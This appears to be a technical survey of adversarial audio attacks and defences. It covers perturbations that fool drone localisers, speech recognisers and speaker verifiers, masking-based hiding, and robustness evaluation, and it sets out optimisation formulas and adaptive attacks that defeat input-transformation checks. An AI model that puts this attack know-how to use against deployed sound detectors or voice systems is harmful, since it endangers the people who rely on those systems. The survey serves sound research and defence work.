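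In *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering*, O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues played altered speech in a small room with 41 dB of background noise. The speech reached the microphone at 60 dB when the loudspeaker was 1 metre away and at 55 dB when it was 3.5 metres away. Without echoes, the extra distance would have lowered the level by about 11 dB, so the walls evidently reflected much of the sound. These figures are for the speech and the perturbation together, so they don't show how loud the perturbation was on its own.

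The SNR at a bystander's position may be very different from the SNR at the microphone. Suppose a drone is far away and equally loud everywhere on the ground, and a speaker 1 metre from the microphone produces a perturbation 20 dB below the drone there, giving an SNR of 20 dB. In the open air, the perturbation is another 20 dB weaker for a guard 10 metres from the speaker, or 40 dB below the drone. If the speaker is instead 10 metres from the microphone and turned up to give the same SNR there, a guard 1 metre from the speaker would hear the perturbation as loudly as the drone.

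### Misleading a drone about its position

*On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2025) limits the perturbation at the speaker. The target is a drone that locates itself in a room by the sound of its own rotors. A ring of microphones around the drone records the rotor noise and its echoes, and a transformer estimates the drone's position on the floor plan. The attacker tries to spoil the estimate with a single speaker.

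The network outputs location coordinates rather than a yes-or-no detection, so no threshold separates success from failure. The experiments took place entirely in simulated rooms, with another neural network supplying the impulse responses, and none involved playing a sound to a flying drone.

The perturbation is a sum of sine waves between 50 Hz and 2 kHz:

s(m) = Σ αₖ · sin(2πk·m/R) over all permitted frequencies k

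where R is the sampling rate. The optimiser adjusts the amplitudes αₖ. It can turn a wave upside down by making αₖ negative, but it can't shift the wave in time. Shor and colleagues also permitted only frequencies that fit the repeating cycle of the rotors, because the drone could easily notice a sound with a different period. This is an attempt at stealth against a second detector, although they didn't test one.

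One perturbation had to work for every position and orientation of the drone. The search maximised the squared position error, minus two penalties:

max(0, peak amplitude − β) + max(0, Σ s(m)² − γ)

The bounds β and γ are enforced by penalties, so the optimiser can exceed them if doing so raises the error by more than the penalty. The printed formula adds the penalties to the error instead of subtracting them, which would reward loudness and is presumably a slip. Shor and colleagues set the largest bounds at no more than half of the drone's average amplitude and power. They don't report the SNR at the microphones. The rotors are right beside the microphones and the speaker is usually farther away, so the perturbation probably arrived weaker, relative to the rotors, than the bounds suggest.

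The mean error rose from just under 5% of the room's extent to 37.4% at the largest bounds. Always predicting the centre of a square room would give a root-mean-square error of 41%, or 29% if the calculation averages over the two coordinates. The loudest perturbations therefore seem to have left the network with little useful information about position.

Raising β from 0.5 to 1 or γ from 1 to 2, the largest values tested, brought almost no further gain. Shor and colleagues take this as the limit of what their attack can achieve, but the result for β, the amplitude cap, may have a simpler cause. If γ limits the plain sum of squares, as the formula indicates, then a sum of 2 spread over even 1,200 samples means a typical amplitude of about 0.04. A sum of sine waves would rarely peak at 12 times that, so a cap of 0.5 would hardly ever take effect, and raising it would change almost nothing.

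Letting the optimiser move the speaker barely helped in the apartment, the largest of the three simulated environments, and roughly doubled the computing time. It helped somewhat more in the two smaller environments when the bounds were tight. Steering the drone's estimate to a chosen point worked for only some points. In the apartment, the attack moved the estimate to one target from nearly everywhere, but with another target the errors were almost unchanged.

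Shor and colleagues then added white noise with a standard deviation σ of up to half that of the drone's sound:

| Bounds | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.025 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.075 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.9% | 6.2% | 8.1% | 11.6% | 14.7% |
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.25 | 22.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| β = 0.5, γ = 0.5 | 34.5% | 33.9% | 32.7% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| β = 1, γ = 2 | 37.2% | 37.1% | 36.9% | 35.8% | 35.0% |

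As noise increases, the total error stays about the same, but the attack contributes less of it. At the largest bounds, the attack adds 32 percentage points in the quietest condition and 20 in the noisiest. Their conclusion that noise doesn't weaken the attack therefore holds only for the total error. The top row also serves as a control. Random noise only 6 dB below the drone's sound tripled the error, and even the weakest attack in the table raised it more than that. The comparison is rough because the noise level refers to the sound the drone receives, while the attack's bounds refer to the speaker.

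### Shifting the rotors to expose the perturbation

The same study proposes a defence that uses the drone's control over its own sound. The drone can shift the timing of all its rotors by j samples, which delays the rotor noise by j samples and leaves the attacker's sound where it was. At moment j of the shifted recording, the rotors therefore make the same sound as at moment 0 of the unshifted one. Subtracting one from the other cancels the rotors:

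recording shifted by j, at moment j − unshifted recording, at moment 0 = perturbation at j − perturbation at 0

Repeating this for every j in a cycle recovers the whole perturbation except for one constant, its value at moment 0. The drone sets that constant to zero and subtracts the recovered waveform from the sound it receives.

With this defence the mean error fell to about 5.7%, compared with 4.87% without an attack. It hardly varied with the bounds, from 5.68% at the tightest to 5.73% at the loosest, so the small remaining loss probably comes from the method and not from how loud the attack is.

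The defence works only if the perturbation repeats in step with the rotors, a restriction meant to keep the attack from standing out. An attacker who changed the sound from one cycle to the next would break the subtraction, though the drone might then detect the odd period. Recovering one waveform also takes several seconds, during which a real drone may move. Shor and colleagues tested the defence without background noise. Subtracting two recordings adds their independent noise, so the recovered perturbation would be noisier than either recording. The method can't work for a fixed microphone used to detect somebody else's drone, because the operator can't control the sound that drone makes.

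### How one sound hides another

A perturbation aimed at a drone's position estimator doesn't have to go unnoticed by people, but most audio attacks target systems that people use. Many of these attacks try to exploit masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder uses a model of hearing to store less detail where masking would hide the loss. An attacker can use the same model to decide where to put a perturbation.

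Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate the limit as follows:

1. The program computes the STFT of the original recording and expresses the power in each cell in decibels. It doesn't know how loudly anyone will play the file, so it shifts the values in each window to make the largest 96 dB.
2. In each window it looks for maskers. A masker must be louder than the neighbouring frequencies, loud enough to hear in silence, and the loudest sound within half a Bark. (The Bark scale divides frequencies into bands that the ear processes more or less together.)
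3. Around each masker the program draws a curve with two slopes. The curve gives the level that another sound must reach at each frequency before a listener can hear it.
4. Adding these curves to the threshold of hearing in silence gives the masking threshold θ(f) for that window.

The attack then adds a penalty to its loss:

average over f of max(0, P(f) − θ(f))

where P(f) is the perturbation's level on the same scale. If the threshold is 50 dB in one cell and 20 dB in another, a perturbation at 56 dB in the first and 15 dB in the second exceeds the limit by 6 dB and 0 dB. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which perturbs recordings to protect voices from cloning, uses the same penalty. Sounds can also mask others that come shortly before or after them, but its model, like that of Qin and colleagues, covers only masking between frequencies.

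The 96 dB reference is a guess about playback volume. If someone plays the file at a higher volume, parts of the perturbation that should be too faint to hear in silence may become audible.

The easiest way to fool a log spectrogram is to fill its quiet cells, but masking hides added sound best in the loud ones. Keeping the perturbation below the masking threshold should therefore usually make an attack less successful. Masking is even harder to use beside a live source, because the attacker has to predict the masking sound. If a drone falls silent or flies off, the perturbation keeps playing without the sound that masked it.

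### Attacks built on a model of hearing

In February 2019, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took thresholds from MP3 compression and used them to scale the gradient in each spectrogram cell. They altered files for the speech recogniser Kaldi and played nothing through the air. A tolerance λ let the perturbation exceed the threshold by a set number of decibels. They also measured the average excess over the threshold, φ. After 500 iterations on speech, the results were:

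| Tolerance λ | SNR of successful examples | Average excess φ | Word errors against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 15.88 dB | 10.11 dB | 2.14% |
| 40 dB | 17.93 dB | 6.53 dB | 11.07% |
| 20 dB | 21.76 dB | 5.49 dB | 36.43% |
| 0 dB | 19.38 dB | 3.05 dB | 138.21% |

The perturbation is quietest with a 20 dB tolerance when measured by SNR, but with no tolerance when measured by φ. The disagreement may arise partly because the SNR column covers only successful examples. The last column shows that the recogniser's output moved steadily further from the attacker's sentence as the perturbation was hidden more thoroughly. The error rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra words. More iterations helped a good deal. With up to 5,000 iterations and hidden sentences short enough for the recording, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded at each of the three tolerances.

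Schönherr and colleagues also tested people in a soundproofed room. Twenty-two listeners transcribed the altered speech about as accurately as the original, with error rates of 12.61% and 12.59%, and none understood the hidden sentence. This doesn't show that the noise was inaudible. In a second test, 27 listeners rated the quality of speech, music and birdsong. They gave higher ratings to perturbations made with the thresholds than to those made without them, but usually rated the originals higher still. They came closest to missing the difference from the original in one of the three birdsong recordings.

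Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online for their listening study and used three tests of increasing difficulty. They then repeated the tests with perturbations optimised to survive the echoes of simulated rooms:

| Version | Heard noise in a single clip | Picked out the original from a pair | Heard any difference in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recording | 19% (6% in the repeat) | 50% expected by guessing | 15% |
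| Attack on files, without masking | 66% | 82% | 76% |
| Attack on files, with masking | 23% | 66% | 24% |
| Attack for rooms, without masking | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Attack for rooms, with masking | 83% | 89% | 71% |

When the audio was supplied as a file, a perturbation masked by the speech always produced the chosen sentence, and listeners who heard one clip at a time reported noise hardly more often than for clean speech. Listeners who heard both versions could tell them apart somewhat better than chance. When the perturbation was also made to survive echoes, listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips and the success rate fell to about 50%, even though the rooms were simulated.

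Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, replaced the hard threshold with a weight. They multiply the perturbation's energy at each frequency by 10^(−0.06·θ), so energy is penalized about a quarter as much where the threshold is 10 dB higher. On 100 speech files, the attack always produced "open the door", with or without the weights. The weights lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means the perturbation had 2.4 times the energy, but they raised the speech quality estimated by the program PESQ from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. Szurley and Kolter describe the attacks as virtually imperceptible, but they did not ask any listeners.

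They also played the attacks in a chamber without echoes. The error figures for a single speaker are hard to interpret, because a reported word error rate of 3 or 4 can't be an ordinary rate for a successful attack. A clearer and more relevant test used two speakers. One played the original speech and the other, about 10 centimetres away, played only the perturbation. The microphone was 15 centimetres from them and received about 67 dBA (decibels weighted for human hearing). With a language model correcting its output, the recogniser transcribed the target phrase exactly in three of four trials. A perturbation can therefore come from its own speaker, at least when that speaker is very close to the source and perfectly synchronised with it.

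In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (March 2026), Protopopov tried to combine masking with playback through a cheap portable speaker and a laptop microphone. The attack produced the exact sentence in 40% of plays with a modest masking penalty, and never without masking. Protopopov credits the penalty, but the masked version also had 11.5 hours of optimisation instead of one, which may explain the improvement. The perturbation was still audible as noise. Strengthening the penalty further took exponentially more iterations, and Protopopov stopped after two days.

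A perturbation designed with a masking model can still be audible. Makarov and colleagues allowed perturbations up to 40 dB above the masking threshold, or 100 times the highest amplitude that the model predicts will be inaudible.

### Equalising and filtering

Abdullah and colleagues objected in 2021 to the usual cap on each sample. Clipping a waveform creates harmonics, which people find harsh, and the cap treats all frequencies alike. Their equalisation attack takes the STFT of each candidate step, Δ, and rescales every cell to the masking threshold M while keeping its phase:

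Δ′ = M · Δ/|Δ|

The threshold limits each step, but the steps add up, so the finished perturbation may exceed it. For each of six pairs of recordings, between 83% and 97% of 100 listeners found Carlini and Wagner's version noisier than the new one. The improvement is convincing, but no pair included the unaltered recording, so the study can't show whether people would notice the new perturbation.

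O'Reilly and colleagues attacked a network that verifies a speaker's identity by filtering the speech itself instead of adding sound to it. Their adaptive filter cuts four seconds of speech into 63 frames and raises or lowers 128 frequency bands in each. They compared it with an attack that adds a perturbation and uses the masking penalty of Qin and colleagues. In a real room, the filter succeeded in 100% of cases at 1 metre, compared with 92.5% for the masked perturbation. At 3.5 metres, both succeeded in 90% of cases.

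The filter changed the waveform more than three times as much as the added hiss did (about 10 dB more). Yet when listeners had to choose which version sounded more like the original, they chose the filtered one in 65.9% of 1,200 judgements. A change in tone colour is apparently easier to overlook than a smaller amount of hiss. But filtering requires control of the original sound, so it doesn't suit an attacker beside a live bird or engine.

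### Plausible instead of inaudible

Travers and colleagues argue that an altered recording only has to be plausible, and that attackers have been wrong to aim for inaudible changes. A recording is plausible if a listener who knows what to expect would accept it as genuine. Nobody can prove that a sound is inaudible to every listener at every volume on every pair of headphones, and an attacker rarely needs it to be.

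In a listening test with recordings for a voice identification system, participants heard six examples with the right answers and then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. Of 150 submissions, 119 passed the checks. Listeners rated clips from a known attack that hides commands in songs as abnormal 93.7% of the time, about as often as clips with obvious inserted tones. They rated unaltered but noisy speech as abnormal 46% of the time. A bank employee investigating a suspicious login would find it odd to hear a song instead of a voice, however pleasant the song sounded.

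With perturbations capped at an amplitude of 0.001, listeners called two of the attacks normal almost as often as the cleanest unaltered speech. But they may not have heard the perturbation, so this result doesn't show whether it sounded plausible. The versions capped at 0.1 are a better test, and their results are mixed. Listeners called an ordinary gradient attack normal slightly more often than noisy genuine speech, but they called the attack that Travers and colleagues designed abnormal 61.77% of the time. That is 15 points worse than noisy genuine speech, although the paper describes it as 15 points better.

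That attack was also designed to evade a second detector, so it maximises the network's loss while keeping the change to the spectrogram small. At one level of success, it halved the largest change in the spectrogram but needed a waveform perturbation 1.25 times as large. The advantage disappeared for larger perturbations.

Other evidence supports the general idea. In a listening study in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), people gave better scores to speech mixed with environmental sounds than to speech mixed with noise. The music played against a wake-word detector in 2019 was fully audible but would hardly be suspicious in a living room. However, plausibility depends on place and time, so birdsong that is ordinary in a wood at dawn would be strange in a server room.

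### Where nobody listens

Many sound detectors, such as wildlife recorders, underwater microphones and sensors along a border, work where no one is present. Making the sound inaudible there doesn't help while the attack is running. Whether the sound is plausible may matter later, and how much depends on the attack.

A false alarm usually leads someone to check. If the system saves the clip, a person may play it and hear chirping noise instead of a drone. The attacker then needs a sound that survives that inspection, or else the attack only wastes the inspector's time. A successful hiding attack produces no detection, so nobody has a reason to open the recording. The argument of Travers and colleagues can therefore be taken further for hiding attacks than they took it. The sound may not even need to seem plausible to humans, which leaves the second detector as the remaining obstacle.

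A second detector could simply flag a sudden rise in level, energy in an unusual band, or a sound that repeats too exactly. Wind, rain and passing vehicles will also trigger some of these checks, so a check's detection rate is informative only alongside its false alarm rate. The right check also depends on what the attacker can access. Travers and colleagues found that one line of code caught every attack that edited their network's spectrogram directly, because a spectrogram of real sound in that format has two mirror-image halves and the edits broke the symmetry. Sound played through a speaker always produces a symmetric spectrogram in that format, so this check would never catch an attack made that way.

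An unattended place may still have other listeners. A submarine's interferer might fool one microphone but still reveal to another vessel that something in the water is making noise.

### Reading a curve of success against SNR

The most informative single result is a curve of attack success rate against SNR. For each recording, the experimenter finds the quietest perturbation that reverses the decision, and the curve shows the share of recordings for which that perturbation is at or below each loudness. If an attack succeeds on half of the recordings at 30 dB and on 95% at 15 dB, a reader can judge how loud the perturbation must be to reach a target success rate. The results reported for the underwater simulation include no such curve.

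The SNR should be measured at the microphone, and only while the target and the perturbation are both present. Averaging over a longer clip makes the attack look quieter, as it did in the study that edited three seconds of a sound event recording. Papers should also report the absolute sound pressure level in decibels, because a perturbation 20 dB below a jet engine is still loud, while one 20 dB below a distant owl may be fainter than the microphone's own noise.

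At very low SNRs, every success-rate curve should approach 100%, because the perturbation drowns out the target. At high SNRs, it should fall towards zero. If it stays well above zero at the highest SNR tested, as it did for household electrical noise in the Universal Fourier Attack, the experiment didn't test perturbations quiet enough to find where the attack fails. A curve that dips as the perturbation gets louder usually indicates a poor search, because a higher loudness limit still allows every quieter perturbation.

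The attack's curve also needs controls, such as a curve for ordinary noise. The horizontal distance between the two shows how much quieter the attack can be than noise with the same effect. If the attack reverses half of the decisions at 30 dB and noise does so at 12 dB, the attack is 18 dB quieter. If noise does so at 28 dB, the difference is only 2 dB, and the detector is fragile even to ordinary noise.

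Comparisons between an adversarial perturbation and random noise depend on how their levels are matched. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) reports success in 65% of cases at a peak amplitude where random noise succeeded far less often. But uniform random noise has only a third of the energy of a perturbation that reaches the peak limit in every sample, so matching peaks can give the attack an advantage of up to 4.8 dB. Matching the energy at the microphone removes that advantage. Playing the perturbation backwards is another useful control, because it preserves the energy, peak and overall spectrum but destroys the optimised pattern in time.

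If the perturbation imitates music or birdsong, the control should be ordinary music or birdsong at the same level, as in the wake-word experiment. If the attack is meant to cause false alarms, the graph should also include results for a recording of the real target at that level, because an attacker who can play one may not need an adversarial sound. Each point on a curve also needs enough trials. Protopopov's 40%, for instance, is four successes in ten plays of one file, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

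## Making detectors harder to deceive

A good defence forces the attacker to play a louder sound for the same success rate, or ensures that their speaker cannot produce any sound that works. It usually also increases missed targets, false alarms or computing time. The benefit can disappear once the attacker knows about the defence and includes it in the optimisation.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the detector on adversarial perturbations. At each training step, a program attacks the current version of the network, then adjusts the weights θ so that the network gives the right answer anyway:

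minimise over θ the average of: max ℓ(D_θ(S(x + δ)), y) over all δ in C

In adversarial training, the inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation in C, the set of allowed perturbations, that most increases the detector's loss. Training makes the detector resist the perturbations in C that the search can find, but doesn't guarantee resistance to any outside C. Each step of the search requires another gradient, which slows training, but the detector needs no extra computation once it is running.

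Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, chose an unusually restricted C. Their attack adds no sound. It multiplies each mel band by a single gain for the whole recording, roughly as a different microphone would. They attacked PaSST, a transformer with 128 mel bands, and CNN14, a convolutional network with 64, so the attacker had only 128 or 64 numbers to adjust. Every gain h starts at 1 and must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attack repeats the update

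h(i) ← clip( h(i) + α · sign( Σ_t ∂ℓ/∂x(i, t) ) )

where x(i, t) is the filtered spectrogram in band i and window t, and α is the step size.

The three datasets contained environmental sounds, spoken words and musical instruments. Dettmer and colleagues trained five copies of each network on each dataset, using standard augmentation that included random changes in overall volume. Even small values of ε sharply reduced the accuracy of both networks on all three datasets, though the paper only plots the accuracies and doesn't list them. As a control, they also searched at random for filters within the same range of gains. The optimised filters reduced accuracy significantly more than the random search did in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, all except CNN14 on musical instruments.

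If the gains multiply the power in each band, ε = 0.5 lets a band change by −3 to +1.8 dB. Differences of that size are realistic, because one phone in the *Metamorph* measurements varied by 6 dB between 2 and 4 kHz. But a real microphone's response usually changes gradually with frequency, whereas this attack may raise one band and lower the next.

The attack may also have missed more damaging filters. At ε = 1 the attacker can silence the recording by setting every gain to zero, but the search did not reliably find that solution. The update formula, as printed, may be part of the reason. A gain changes loud moments more than quiet ones, so by the chain rule each term in the sum should be multiplied by the original spectrogram value, but the formula omits this factor.

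Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST on these filters, with ten values of ε from 0.1 to 1. Even the weakest training made the network much more accurate under attack. Accuracy still fell when the test attack was stronger than the one used in training, and it dropped slightly on unfiltered sound. On the two larger datasets, training took up to ten times as long. The environmental sounds remained the easiest to attack, perhaps because that dataset had only 1,200 training clips.

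The test used the same attack as the training, so it can't show whether the network also became more robust to added sound. Since an attacker can't filter a live source, the training is probably most useful for making a detector work with unfamiliar microphones.

### Birdsong and synthetic speech

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* found a similar benefit on ordinary recordings. The study trained two networks on close recordings of individual birds, then tested how well they recognised species in seven collections of field recordings. Adversarial training raised mean average precision on unaltered recordings from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for the other. In a collection with heavy background noise and overlapping calls, the second network improved from 0.25 to 0.32.

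The networks became only slightly harder to attack. During training, the perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.1 standard deviations of the spectrogram's values, yet an attack limited to half of that left every network with a robustness score below 0.01, where 1 means that the attack has no effect. Against an attack limited to 0.01 standard deviations, training raised the second network's score from 0.03 to 0.15. One likely reason for the small improvement is that training used a single gradient step to find each perturbation, while the test attack used ten.

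The results also depended heavily on the kind of attack. When the attack tried to disrupt the second network's internal representation instead of its output, the same training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.56 at a limit of 0.05, which alone would have made the defence look strong.

The detector of synthetic speech in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* trains on perturbations between 4 and 8 kHz only. The aim is to stop the network from relying on faint high-frequency cues that noise or compression easily destroys. These were the equal error rates on unaltered speech, with fakes from generators that the detector had not encountered in training:

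| Band perturbed during training | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19% |
| 4–8 kHz | 0.91% |
| 0–8 kHz | 1.15% |
| 0–4 kHz | 1.28% |

Training on the high band gave the best result, but the comparison covers only unaltered speech, so it doesn't show which band makes the detector hardest to fool.

The paper tested its complete system against the attack on 0 to 4 kHz, a band the attacker chose because the adversarial training didn't cover it. The attack raised the undefended detector's error rate to 22.10%, but the complete system's only to 7.93%. This is a large improvement, but 7.93% is still 15 times the system's error rate on unaltered speech, and the attack was allowed to change each pixel by only half as much as in training. The complete system also has a second new component, which chooses how much to compress the audio features. The paper doesn't attack a detector that has only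 the adversarial training, so the training's share of the improvement is unknown.

Finding each perturbation in five gradient steps increased training time by about 115%, and ten steps by about 220%. A single step added only 25%, but a larger version of the detector trained this way did slightly worse on unaltered speech than the same version without adversarial training (1.02% against 0.95%).

All three studies perturbed spectrograms. To protect a detector from sounds played through a speaker, adversarial training should search over waveforms that the speaker can emit, with random delays and room responses, as in the playback attacks. Training on this smaller set might also preserve more of the network's accuracy on clean sound.

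### Limiting what the detector hears

A detector can also discard the parts of a recording where a perturbation could hide. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, did this for the speech recogniser Kaldi. They accepted that some attacks would succeed and tried to make those attacks audible. One filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Another compares each STFT cell with the masking threshold H(f, t) and deletes the faint ones:

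X(f, t) ← 0 if its level is at most H(f, t) + Φ

With Φ = 0, this filter removes only sound that people shouldn't be able to hear. Higher values also remove some audible sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained the recogniser on filtered speech, so it learned to recognise speech without the removed sound.

They then attacked 50 recordings, trying to make the recogniser output "send secret financial report". The attacker knew the whole system, including both filters, and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. The SNR in this table is an average over short segments of each successful example:

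| Filtering | Word errors on clean speech | Successful attacks | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, attack without masking | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| None, attack with masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Both filters, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Both filters, Φ = 6 dB | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Both filters, Φ = 12 dB | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
| Both filters, Φ = 14 dB | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

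The paper's main result is that the defence forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. This is the difference between 8.71 and −15.62 dB, so it depends on just two successful attacks. The 13 dB difference at Φ = 6 is more reliable, because most attacks succeeded there.

The attack may have failed at high Φ partly because its search was weak. It sets the gradient to zero in every cell that the filter deletes, so the gradient doesn't show that raising a deleted cell above the threshold would restore it. The higher Φ is, the more cells this affects. Replacing the abrupt threshold with a gradual one during the search might produce more successes. Even if the search was adequate, no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

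Narrowing the band on its own had little effect on the SNR of successful perturbations. With the masking filter switched off, the average was 7.8 dB when the recogniser used 300 to 7,000 Hz and 7.3 dB when it used only 300 to 3,000 Hz. The attacker put the energy into the remaining band. But fewer attacks succeeded in the narrower band, 11 of 20 compared with 18 of 20 in the wider one.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 people to rate the quality of altered speech, music and birdsong, and concluded that listeners clearly noticed the perturbations aimed at the filtered recogniser. Nobody would hear them at an unattended microphone, but the defence could still help there indirectly. A perturbation 13 dB louder needs about 20 times the power, which a small speaker may not be able to deliver, and it is easier for an automatic check on sound level to detect.

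A threshold based on human hearing is also a poor choice for most sound detectors. Wind can make a distant drone inaudible to people while leaving traces of it in the spectrogram, and the masking filter would delete those traces. A floor set just above the site's usual background noise would make more sense. In a detector that computes 20 log₁₀(|X| + ε), if ε is raised from 0.001 to 0.01, the attacker needs ten times the amplitude, or 20 dB more, to brighten a silent cell by the same number of decibels. However, raising the floor also makes the detector less sensitive to targets near or below it.

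### Comparing two versions of a recording

An input check leaves the network as it is and looks for signs of an attack. Coda and colleagues tried a common one against the Universal Fourier Attack: comparing the output before and after a slight alteration, which often undoes an adversarial perturbation. With an alteration g, a binary detector would flag a recording if

|z(x) − z(g(x))| > t

where t is a tolerance chosen on clean recordings.

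In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on speech recognisers, comparing transcripts instead of scores. They tried five alterations. Three are simple: weakening very low and very high frequencies, rounding each sample to 6 bits, and lowering the sampling rate and restoring it. The fourth converts the recording to a mel spectrogram and back. The fifth, linear predictive coding, rebuilds the speech from a simple model of the vocal tract.

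Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition, which took no account of the check, all five alterations worked almost perfectly. Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the check. The new attack minimises

ℓ(x + δ) + ℓ(g(x + δ))

where ℓ measures how far the transcript is from the attacker's sentence. Both versions of the recording should then produce the same false transcript, leaving the check with no difference to find. This table gives the average peak level of the perturbation, relative to the recording's peak, at which the check did no better than guessing:

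| Alteration | Detection accuracy, unaware attacker | Level that defeats the check | Extra level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 99.5% | −44.1 dB | 1.2 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | −36.7 dB | 8.6 dB |
| Resampling | 100% | −32.7 dB | 12.6 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | −16.7 dB | 28.6 dB |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 100% | −15.1 dB | 30.2 dB |

The first test made the five checks look equally good, but against an informed attacker, filtering gives about 1 dB of protection and the mel conversion about 30 dB. Testing with an old attack shows only that the old attack is fragile. A defended detector is still a function of the recording, and an attacker who knows that function can optimise against it.

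Even an informed attacker needs a suitable gradient. Hussain and colleagues first used a shortcut that calculates the gradient as if the alteration changed nothing. It defeated filtering and rounding but failed against the mel conversion and linear predictive coding. The attack succeeded against those two only after they wrote differentiable versions of them. An experimenter who stopped at the shortcut would have concluded that both checks were unbreakable. The last two levels in the table are likewise upper limits, because a better search might succeed with a quieter sound.

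These checks would probably protect a present-or-absent detector less than a speech recogniser. As Hussain and colleagues point out, an attacker trying to fool a speech recogniser must make both versions of the recording produce the right characters throughout a sentence, while a binary detector requires only two scores that are close together and on the wrong side of the threshold. The checks could also wrongly flag faint but genuine targets, because their scores may change a lot when the program alters the recording.

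Some adversarial recordings are also stable enough to pass such a check without special preparation. Torp and colleagues' newly generated recordings still produced the attacker's label about 74% of the time on one of the public encoders they targeted after resampling to 8 kHz and back, which removes everything above 4 kHz.

### Attackers with different amounts of knowledge

*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of testing a defence against several kinds of informed attacker. The system it describes protects phone calls from cloned voices. The caller's phone emits ultrasound, records how it reflects from the moving mouth and jaw, and adds a hidden signal to the outgoing audio, derived from both the reflections and the speech. A detector on the other phone checks for a valid watermark. An attacker with a cloned voice wants this detector to give a false positive.

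Hao and colleagues added perturbations directly to the detector's input and counted how often it accepted fake speech. One attacker had full access to the network. Another knew its design and training procedure and trained a copy, which ended up with different weights:

| Limit on each sample | Copy with different weights | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6% | 31% |
| 0.002 | 16% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 61% | 98% |
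| 0.01 | 81% | 99% |

An attacker who could only query the detector, up to 500 times, succeeded less than 5% of the time. Random noise never succeeded, even with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the perturbations worked because of their shape and not their energy. Three optimisers with full access to the detector gave nearly the same results, which makes it less likely that a faulty gradient was hiding further weaknesses.

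Hao and colleagues also examined whether an attack is fast enough for a live call. The successful attacks took more than ten times as long as the system's own processing, and they conclude that this delay limits the attacks in practice. The delay matters mainly for an attacker who improvises, because a scammer with a script could compute the perturbations before dialling. A trained network can also generate perturbations in milliseconds (the codec attack took 4 per clip), and a universal perturbation needs no computation during the call. Hao and colleagues did not test trained networks or universal perturbations.

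A simpler attack, which combined replayed speech with ultrasound reflections from another person saying the same sentence, got 37% of recordings past the detector. The defence can also fail for honest callers. The detector recognised 93% of genuine watermarked speech under clean conditions but only 1% after compression to AAC, a common audio format.

### What a robustness test should report

A robustness test report should start with the threat model: whether the attacker wants to hide a sound or cause a false alarm, what they know about the network and the defence, and whether they can compute the perturbation in advance. Results for several levels of attacker knowledge are more useful than results for one, because a defence that fails against an attacker with full access may still work against one who has to build a copy of the network.

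If the test plays sound through a speaker, the report should also describe which sounds the speaker can emit and give the levels of the target and the perturbation separately, as measured at the microphone. The experimenter should repeat the test with a better speaker, since an attacker can buy one.

To compare a detector with and without a defence, the experimenter should reset the detection threshold after adding the defence, so that both versions have the same false-alarm rate on clean background sound, and then compare how many targets they detect with and without an attack. Suppose a defence lowers every score by 1 and the threshold stays the same. False-alarm attacks become harder, but the detector also misses more real targets, and hiding them becomes easier. Raising the threshold by 1 would have the same effect without the defence.

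The final test should use rooms, microphones and background noise that are new to both the attacker and the defender. If the defender trained on the test room, the detector may have learned that room's echoes, and if the attacker optimised for it, the attack will look stronger than it would elsewhere. Repeated testing creates a similar problem. *Proteus* (2026) describes a program that searches for the combinations of ordinary audio changes that most degrade a synthetic-speech detector, and its developers use the findings to retrain the detector. This is sensible, but they would need to keep some kinds of change out of training to find out whether the detector has become more robust in general.

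Finally, the report should include tests of both versions of the detector with ordinary sounds at the same received level as the perturbation. Detectors can be surprisingly fragile to such sounds, and an attacker facing a weaker detector could play music instead of optimising a perturbation. In *DeePen* (2025), six detectors of synthetic speech had accuracies of 92% to 100% on a standard collection. Background noise reduced these to between 47% and 93%, and background music to between 22% and 64%.
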